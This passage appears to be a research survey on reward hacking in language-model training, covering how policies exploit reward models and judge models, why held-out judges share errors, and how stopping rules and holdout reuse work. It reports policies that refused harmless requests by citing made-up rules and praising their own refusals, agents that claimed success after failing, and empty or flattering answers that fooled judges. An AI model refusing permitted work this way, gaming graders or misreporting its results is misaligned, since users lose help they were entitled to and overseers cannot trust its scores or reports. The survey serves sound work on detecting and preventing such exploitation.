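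The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39% of cases. The reward models conflicted with people most often over jargon and vagueness, at over 50%, and least often over lists, at about 15%, because people liked lists too. The commercial judges, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, chose the more flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

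All four reward models were trained on the same public dataset of comparisons. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers was formatted as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. In the test pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences, but −0.12 with people's. Training seems to have turned modest tendencies in the data into much stronger ones, although correlations alone can't establish that.

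*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions that each could answer correctly. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred answers that agreed with it in 24% to 63% of cases. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same wrong answer stated with doubt.

The oldest of the five models favored long answers, while several newer ones penalized them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. If a policy exploited the old model by padding its answers, it would lose points with those newer ones, and the gap between the scores would reveal the exploitation. Flattery would be harder to detect with any of the five. Fein and colleagues could reduce the biases about length and doubt by removing one direction from the models' internal representations, but this did not work for agreement with the user,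 because it also weakened the models' preference for agreeing with users who were right.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents that failed at a task and admitted it with agents that failed and claimed success. Five judge models, each used in five ways, all tended to rate the false claims as more successful. Their AUC was between 0.18 and 0.30, which means they ranked the false claim above the honest admission in at least 70% of pairs. Training a policy against one of these judges would reward it for hiding its failures, and adding the other four as monitors would not help because they share the same error.

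Some faults are common to many models but not all. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed during a training run that a policy's answers had shrunk to only stock opening phrases. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted these answers even though it had the correct answer to compare them with. Huang and colleagues' mathematical verifiers had similar weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues then measured how often many different judges accepted ten such empty answers to questions in a range of subjects.

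| Judge | Average over ten empty answers | Most successful one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Llama-3-70B would have been a poor monitor for the run that collapsed, and Claude 4 a good one. Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments did not reliably help, but training on counterexamples helped. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 answers to their first sentence, labeled them wrong and added them to a verifier's training data. The resulting verifiers accepted almost none of the empty answers, even though the added data contained no empty answers. But a developer can only write counterexamples for a fault that someone has already noticed.

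### A policy that fooled its monitor

All these tests use answers that researchers prepared in advance, so they can identify errors that an optimizer could exploit but can't show whether it will. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* includes runs in which an optimizer did exploit such errors.

With that study's smallest judges, the usual gap opened between the training judge's scores and those from gpt-oss-120b, which had also labeled the judges' training data. When the training judge was a reasoning model with 4 or 8 billion parameters, the two scores rose together. The gpt-oss-120b scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then suddenly sped up.

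The researchers found out why by reading the answers. Across more than 100 answers, one policy based on Llama-3.1-8B consistently refused harmless requests by citing a made-up rule, then praised its own refusal, a pattern it had learned. The instructions for gpt-oss-120b already warned against manipulation, and rewriting them to target this pattern did not fix the problem.

The exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, although that model was not used in training, judged different prompts and compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them. On a creative-writing benchmark, it preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which ranked the policy, a small model, above Gemini 2.5. Both judges that the exploit worked on are OpenAI models, so it might not have worked on a judge from another company. The policies based on other models scored lower on this benchmark.

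The shared error probably arose because the researchers first trained the reasoning judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. When they skipped that step, gpt-oss-120b gave the resulting policies low scores, and the gap returned. Yet the two versions of the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well on ordinary answers (85.9 and 85.1, where 100 is perfect agreement), so a developer could not have predicted from these figures which judge would produce a visible gap. Training a proxy to imitate the model that will later monitor it seems especially risky.

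### One verifier against a panel of three

The fullest study of a held-out panel is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts that a good answer should mention. A verifier checked which criteria the answer met, and the reward was those criteria's share of the total weight.

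Each subject had two training runs, one with a weak verifier and one with a strong verifier. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same criteria but never supplied any reward. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with it on 92% in both subjects.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit. They then calculated

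$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

If the verifier newly credits criteria with a total weight of 20, and all three panel members reject criteria worth 8 of that, the rate is 40%. Counting only new credits separates what the policy is learning from what it could already do.

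With the weak verifier, the training score rose sharply, but the panel's score rose much less and then leveled off. The exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel judged that most of what the policy was learning to get credit for was missing from its answers. The exploitation rate rose similarly in medicine for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

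With the strong verifier, the training and panel scores stayed close together. The exploitation rate was between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. A better verifier therefore removed most, but not all, of the exploitation that the panel could detect.

Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, support the panel's assessment of the weak verifier. The policy trained against that verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained against the strong verifier ended at 0.316.

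Requiring all three panel members to reject a criterion avoids many false alarms, but it misses a case of exploitation if even one member shares the verifier's error. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds.

Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted the 53,447 wrong credits by type. In 36% of cases, the verifier had accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it had credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported, and in 29% it had accepted a related but different claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. They suspect that the mistakes come from the difficulty of checking rubrics in general. If so, the panel members probably make some of them too, though two verifiers can make the same kinds of mistakes on different answers.

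### When every grader used the same rubric

With the strong verifier in medicine, monitoring would have given little sign of a problem. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the three panel models compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows how the trained policy's ratings differed from the original model's, on a 1-to-7 scale, when the judges had no rubric.

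| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including content. Among nearly 13,000 criteria, those that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the policy went from satisfying 27.6% of the first group to 42.5%, but fell slightly on the second, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became almost three times as long and contained more false claims. These are correlations, and nobody has yet repeated the training with rebalanced rubrics to test the explanation.

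The shared error in this case came from the rubric, which the verifier and all three panel members applied, mostly correctly, and not from the models' weights or training data. Asking the same models a different question exposed the error, but adding a fourth company's model to the panel would not have. HealthBench could not expose it either, because 76% of the weight in its criteria also rewards answers for containing something.

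The judges without rubrics may have been wrong. They too are language models, and physicians did not compare the same answers. The judges were also instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it makes the judges more likely to rule against long answers. Even so, the disagreement gave the developers a reason to look for a problem that the agreement between verifier and panel had hidden.

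### A diagnostic that needs no verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that uses only the policy's own probabilities. They call it the self-internalization gap, and it measures how differently the policy answers when it can see the rubric. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric into the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then compute how probable the policy finds those same answers with and without the rubric:

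$$\Delta = \text{average}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer written with the rubric in view, and the logarithms are averages per token. If the logarithms average −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, $\Delta$ is −0.3. A value near zero means the policy already answers much as it would with the rubric in view.

In all four runs, $\Delta$ followed the panel's score closely during training, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak verifiers, $\Delta$ stalled or reversed midway through training, while the verifiers' own scores kept rising until the end or close to it.

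The check works only if the policy still writes good answers when it sees the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues used the panel to confirm this for the two runs with the weak verifier, where those answers scored well throughout. The measure needs no verifier during training, but trusting it in a new setting would first require a similar test.

This diagnostic shares the rubric's mistakes, though not a verifier's. In the medical run with the strong verifier, $\Delta$ kept improving until the final checkpoint, although judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

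### How far to trust agreement

If a held-out proxy rises in step with the training proxy, the policy is probably not exploiting large errors that the training proxy alone makes. This check is useful because such errors are common and can ruin a run, as they did with GPT-4o-mini. Exploits also often fail to transfer between models. Most of the images evolved to fool one network did not get the same label from a network with a different architecture. Since the optimizer isn't rewarded for fooling the held-out proxy, an exploit works on both proxies only if they share the error by chance or through a common source.

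But models' errors usually have common sources, so additional models provide less new information than the same number of independent models would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together they provided only as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges, and no way of weighting their votes could raise that to three. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

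Agreement between the training proxy and the monitor also becomes less informative as the proxy improves. A weak proxy makes many errors that the monitor doesn't, and their scores soon diverge when a policy exploits those errors. A strong proxy makes fewer such errors, so the monitor shares a larger fraction of the errors that remain. If the gap between their scores is small after a switch to a better verifier, the answers could be good, or the policy could now be exploiting errors that the monitor also makes.

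Afrin and Shihab proved that scores alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the judges' accuracy and find their shared mistakes. For monitoring, those examples must include answers from the optimized policy, because the mistakes that matter may rarely occur in ordinary answers.

A common fault can be found without reading many examples. If 5% of a policy's answers have an obvious defect, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one defective answer. The refusals that fooled GPT-4.1 were in every answer the researchers inspected, so reading one or two would have been enough to find them.

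The hard part is recognizing the fault, which requires information from a source that doesn't share the error. Anyone can see that a chatbot has refused a harmless request, but spotting a subtle medical mistake takes a physician. If annotators are too easily impressed by lists, more ratings from the same kind of annotators will not reveal it. Langevin and colleagues' classifiers all gave high scores to molecules that may have been useless as drugs. A chemist or a stability test could have shown whether they were, but another activity classifier could not.

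## How should the signal be used to stop, and when does using it spoil it?

A company that monitors optimization with a held-out proxy has to use the proxy's score curves to decide when to stop. Each such decision also favors whatever the proxy overrates, so the more often the company acts on the scores, the less it can trust them.

### A stopping procedure

The first three steps come before the run starts.

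1. Reserve a set of prompts, have the starting chatbot answer them, and score the answers with every proxy. Put the proxies on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Use the same answers to estimate how much the held-out score rises for each unit of training score. This gives the expected gap. (The tolerance interval is a more careful version of this baseline.)
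3. Choose the stopping rule, the size of change to ignore as noise, and how often to check. A company that chooses these after seeing the curves can easily talk itself into a rule that keeps its favorite checkpoint.
4. At each checkpoint, have the chatbot answer the same prompts, and score the answers with every proxy.
5. For each prompt, subtract the earlier checkpoint's held-out score from the new one. The average of these differences is the change. Its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts.
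6. Apply the rule, ignoring changes smaller than two standard errors.
7. When the rule calls for a stop, go back to the best earlier checkpoint, score it on fresh prompts, and have people read a sample of its answers.

Using the same prompts at every checkpoint makes comparisons between checkpoints much more precise. Suppose held-out scores have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, and scores from two checkpoints on the same prompts have a correlation of 0.8. With 500 prompts, the standard error of the change in mean score is $\sqrt{2(1-0.8)/500}$, or about 0.03. With different prompts at each checkpoint, it would be about 0.06.

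### Three rules on one run

The table shows a made-up run with four held-out proxies, A to D. Only proxy A shares an error with the training proxy. The last column shows the true value, which the company cannot see. Every change has a standard error of about 0.03.

| Step | Training score | A | B | C | D | Average of A–D | Gap | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
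| 100 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 300 | 1.90 | 1.52 | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 1.40 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 400 | 2.30 | 1.88 | 1.52 | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.60 | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| 500 | 2.60 | 2.24 | 1.46 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.65 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 600 | 2.90 | 2.56 | 1.30 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 1.61 | 1.29 | 0.75 |
| 700 | 3.20 | 2.84 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.51 | 1.69 | 0.45 |

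The company could stop when the gap passes a threshold, when the average held-out score stops rising, or when at least half of the held-out proxies' scores have stopped rising.

| Rule | Stops at step | Goes back to step | True value there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap above 0.4 | 300 | 200 | 0.70 |
| Average more than 0.06 below its best | 700 | 500 | 0.95 |
| At most half of the proxies still rising | 500 | 400 | 1.05 |

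The gap threshold stops the run while the chatbot is still improving. Subtracting the expected gap from the measured one fixes this. If the held-out score normally rises by 0.75 for each unit of training score, the expected gap is 0.58 at step 400 and 0.65 at step 500. A rule that stops when the measured gap exceeds the expected gap by more than 0.2 would stop at step 500 and go back to step 400, the true peak.

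Averaging the proxy scores stops the run too late because proxy A's large gains offset the decline in the other three. Counting how many proxies improve, as in ME-TRPO's 70% rule, gives A the same weight as each of the others.

Counting works here only because most of the held-out proxies do not share the error. If C and D had given the same scores as A, three of the four would still have been rising at step 700. The average would have been 2.40, exactly what the baseline predicts, and the true value would still have fallen to 0.45. Proxy B's decline would have been the only useful warning, so it helps to plot each held-out proxy separately and read the answers on which one diverges from the others.

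### How patient to be

A long run gives noise many chances to trigger a stop. If quality isn't changing, a single check has about a 2.3% chance of showing a fall of two standard errors or more. Over 40 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 60%. Requiring two such falls in a row before stopping cuts that chance to about 2%.

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of patience on a simulated computing platform that trains models for many customers. Its rule stops a run after $k$ consecutive declines in an evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. In 60% of the simulated reinforcement learning runs, quality peaked a little past halfway and then fell, while in the rest it rose until the end.

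With $k = 2$, the rule caught 99% of the declining runs, and 98% of the runs it stopped were declining. When the platform instead stopped every reinforcement learning run at a fixed point, 43% of the stopped runs were healthy. A rule that stopped runs once the training loss leveled off missed more than half of the declining runs.

With $k = 4$ the rule almost never stopped a run, because the platform checked each run after every 15% of its training, which left only about three checks after a typical peak. Patience therefore has to be set according to how often runs are checked. Checking every 5% saved 24% of the planned computation, while checking every 30% saved less than 1%.

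The simulated evaluation score was the true quality plus random noise, so these results help with choosing $k$ but do not show that a real held-out proxy would fall when quality does. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) provides some evidence from real training, using a detector of exploitation to decide when to stop. GPT-4 preferred the resulting chatbots to those trained to the end against the same kind of reward model, with or without a KL penalty. The paper attributes this to the penalty also holding back useful changes, whereas stopping does not restrict the policy before the detector fires.

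### What a monitor costs

Comparisons reserved for a held-out proxy are not available to the training proxy. How much this hurts depends on how much data there is. In the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 50,000 to 25,000 reduces the gain by only about 3%. A chemist with 40 known active molecules loses much more by holding out 20. Coste and colleagues trained every ensemble member on all the data because smaller portions made the individual models worse.

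Held-out proxies also take computation to run. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their panel's checks, which covered every criterion for 300 prompts at each checkpoint, as expensive and out of reach in many settings. Checking a sample still takes much less computation than using the same models for the reward. Suppose training grades 1,000 answers per step, and a held-out judge checks 300 answers every 25 steps, an average of 12 per step. Even if that judge needs 20 times as much computation per answer as the training grader, monitoring adds only about a quarter to the computation used for grading, whereas training against the judge would multiply it by 20.

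*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses one verifier to supply the reward and stronger "golden" verifiers to grade the evaluation answers. The paper acknowledges that the verifiers could still share biases as the policy's outputs change.

### How use wears out the monitor

Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and their held-out scores have independent errors with a standard error of 0.1. The highest score is on average 1.87 standard errors too high, so a company that picks that checkpoint and reports its score overstates the checkpoint's true score by about 0.19 on average.

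In practice the excess is usually smaller, because neighboring checkpoints answer the same prompts in similar ways. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the excess drops to about 0.08. But companies rarely stop at one run. A company that tries 100 settings and saves 20 checkpoints of each chooses among 2,000 scores, and with independent errors the excess is 0.34. Afrin and Shihab prove that this kind of overstatement is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log K}$ for $K$ candidates whose errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The bound also holds when later candidates depend on earlier scores, but only if the errors still meet this condition given everything observed earlier in the search. They no longer do once the search has adapted to favor what the monitor overrates.

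A fresh measurement removes the part of the excess that comes from chance. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) studies how to get one without collecting new scores when a judge has already scored each candidate $K$ times. The method picks the winner using $K-1$ of the scores and evaluates it with the remaining one, repeats this so that each score is held out once, and averages the results. This estimate is correct on average for a selector that uses $K-1$ scores. Shah and Li prove that no calculation on the same table of scores can give an estimate that is correct on average for a selector that uses all $K$, although one new score for the winner is enough. For checkpoints, the $K$ scores could come from $K$ separate batches of prompts.

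This works only if the errors of the scores are independent. Shah and Li also give a formula for scores that share part of their error. If each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$ and the selection used $J$ scores, then a new score is expected to repeat this fraction of the winner's overstatement:

$$\frac{J\rho}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

With $J = 4$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the fraction is 80%. A held-out proxy that scores flattery too highly will also do so on new prompts, so using new prompts doesn't fix most of that problem.

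Tuning over many runs makes this worse. In the model $R_2 = V + S + e_2$, the held-out proxy's own error $e_2$ averaged zero because nothing had selected for it. If a company keeps whichever of 100 runs has the highest $R_2$, that is best-of-100 selection on the held-out proxy, and the chosen run tends to have a high $e_2$ as well as a high $V$ and $S$. Choosing settings this way makes the held-out proxy a training proxy, even though no gradient passes through it. Correcting for this takes a new held-out proxy, not just new prompts.

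### Holdout sets built for repeated use

Statisticians have worked out how to reuse a holdout set safely, at least where the problem is chance. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* shows how large the problem can be with an experiment on random data. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples, with 10,000 random attributes and random labels. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy was above 63% on both sets, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. A company does something similar when it combines all the small changes to its training recipe that seemed to raise the held-out score.

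The paper's algorithm, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from the holdout set. When the analyst asks for the average of some quantity between 0 and 1, Thresholdout computes it on both the training set and the holdout set. If the two averages differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. Otherwise it returns the holdout average with some noise added, and deducts one from a budget. In the experiment, this prevented the false 63%.

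The training average is only a first guess, and the guarantee also holds for guesses from other sources. A company could therefore use its baseline to predict the held-out score from the training score, and take that prediction as the first guess. It would then see the actual held-out score, with noise added, only when the prediction was clearly wrong.

With the theorem's constants, the formal guarantee requires about 14 million holdout examples to answer 100 questions to within 0.1, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten. The experiment worked with 10,000 because it used much less noise than the proof requires.

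Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a simpler method for machine learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of 0.01 an entrant can see at most about 100 improvements, however many times they submit. This limits what they can learn about the hidden labels. The Ladder's worst-case error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas an attacker can make the usual leaderboard's error grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

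A version of the Ladder without a preset margin requires an improvement of one standard error, computed from paired differences as in step 5 above. Blum and Hardt attacked both this version and an ordinary leaderboard by submitting random labels and combining the submissions that happened to score well. The ordinary leaderboard soon showed a large false improvement, while the Ladder showed only a small one. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, where little overfitting had occurred, the two methods produced nearly the same ranking.

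The Ladder works well for choosing a checkpoint but not for detecting exploitation. In the made-up run above, it would report an average of 1.65 at step 500 and then repeat that number. The company would not learn whether the held-out score had leveled off or was falling, and a falling score is its best evidence of exploitation. One solution is to apply an automatic stopping rule to the full curve and show the people tuning the run only whether to stop.

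A monitor shared by several teams needs more data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant controls. Ten teams that tune their own runs against the same held-out prompts and share what they learn are in much the same position as one entrant with ten accounts.

Thresholdout and the Ladder both assume that the holdout examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and guarantee that the reported average is close to the average over that distribution. For a held-out proxy, this is the average score it would give the chatbot's answers to all prompts in the distribution. The guarantee does not cover the difference between that score and the true value. This difference includes both $e_2$ and $S$, and would remain even with unlimited prompts. A company could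 get a guarantee about human approval by having people rate the answers to the reserved prompts, but it would need new ratings for each checkpoint because the answers change.

### Putting the held-out models into the reward

A company with several reward models may decide that it is better to prevent exploitation than to monitor it. The most favorable evidence for prevention comes from Coste and colleagues, who optimized a chatbot with 1.4 billion parameters against ensembles of five reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters each. All five learned from the same comparisons, based on 46,000 prompts, and differed only in random seed. The gold model had 7 billion parameters.

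"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" compared single reward models with three ways of combining the scores of five: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for variance. In best-of-$n$ sampling with $n$ up to $12{,}500$, all three raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, the plain average still led to overoptimization, but the lowest score and the variance penalty did not.

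Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the lowest score and the variance penalty each reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss in performance. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a KL penalty of 0.2, and the chatbot ended up significantly worse.

Eisenstein and colleagues had less success with ensembles, which still rewarded habits such as turning answers into lists. One likely reason is that people labeled their data. In Coste and colleagues' setup, the model that labeled the data also served as the ground truth, so apart from the random flips, the five reward models had no labeler bias to share.

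Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five models disagreed during reinforcement learning. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the variance among their scores rose to about 2.5 times its starting level when the reward was the plain average, but rose by only about 20% when the reward penalized variance. The gold scores confirm that the penalty reduced exploitation. A company without a gold model could not be sure, because the variance would also stay low if the policy switched from exploiting errors specific to one model to exploiting errors the models share.

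*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of an ensemble failing through a shared error. A small language model was trained to solve school mathematics problems, with a reward based on how confidently evaluator models answered "Yes" when asked whether its solution was correct. With a single evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become full of statements that the answer was the only logical conclusion.

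In this experiment, averaging four evaluators from different model families made the reward curve smoother, but training still collapsed because the policy found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. Stopping early, based on accuracy against known answers, avoided the collapse but did not fix the weakness. Showing the evaluator the correct answers to just 1% of the training problems worked better than adding three evaluators, and largely prevented the collapse.

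Whether a monitor keeps working also depends on how training uses it. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) studies monitors that read a model's internal states instead of its answers. In some runs, the monitor's output changed the reward. In others, it was added to the loss as a penalty, so training could lower it by adjusting the internal states directly. The researchers then replayed 553 labeled responses through the trained models. The monitors used in the reward still flagged nearly all the exploiting responses, with few false alarms. The monitors used in the loss flagged none, for all four kinds of monitor and all three random seeds.

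So using a monitor in the reward does not always ruin it. But the replayed responses were the same for every model, so the test shows only that the monitors could still detect exploits like those in the labeled set, not that they would detect a new one that a policy had found by avoiding the monitors.

### Searching for disagreement and training on it

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model to find the first one's mistakes before the chatbot does. They train a separate policy whose reward is, in effect, the score gap:

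$$R_{\text{adv}} = R_1 - \lambda R_2 \quad \text{if } R_1 \text{ is above the starting chatbot's average for that prompt}$$

Answers below that average receive a large penalty instead. The weight $\lambda$ is around 10, so the policy mostly searches for answers that the second model scores very low and the first still scores above average. With equal weights, the search succeeded far less often, perhaps because it could end on answers that both models scored high but by different amounts.

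The search worked on leading reward models. Human judges agreed that the answers it found were worse than ordinary ones in 100% of cases for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model and 79% for Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model. Skywork's model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, Nvidia's smaller model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nvidia's larger model to answers without punctuation.

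Bukharin and colleagues also used a gold model to check whether disagreement between two reward models predicts bad answers. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score among the starting chatbot's ordinary answers (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation among the answers from the search (−0.70). This supports ignoring small gaps on individual answers and taking large ones seriously.

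They then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training comparisons, each labeled as worse than an ordinary answer, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Chatbots trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps. The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

In the experiments with a gold model, however, the chatbot's best score was only slightly higher than with ordinary training. The main benefit was that the score did not decline afterward. A company with a reliable stopping signal could get most of that benefit by stopping an ordinary run near its peak, so it has much less to gain from the retraining than a company without one.

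Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their search misses answers that all the reward models wrongly rate highly. The retraining also makes the second model less useful as a monitor. The first model has learned to reject what the second rejects, so its remaining errors are more likely to be ones the second shares. When the search stops finding disagreements, the first model may be sound, or the two models may now make the same mistakes.

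### Keeping one model back

Putting every available model into the reward improves the reward but leaves no independent check. A compromise is to train on most of them and hold one out. Afrin and Shihab build their ensembles from five models and keep a sixth, from the Llama family, out of every ensemble.

Keeping one model out of the reward may weaken the reward only slightly. Coste and colleagues found that going from three reward models to four improved results noticeably, but going from four to five usually helped little. In the Gaussian example, best-of-100 selection raises the true value by 1.97 with an average of four proxies and by 1.98 with five. The held-out model should be the one least like the others. If the company later uses that model's warnings to retrain the reward, it needs a new held-out model to monitor the next run.
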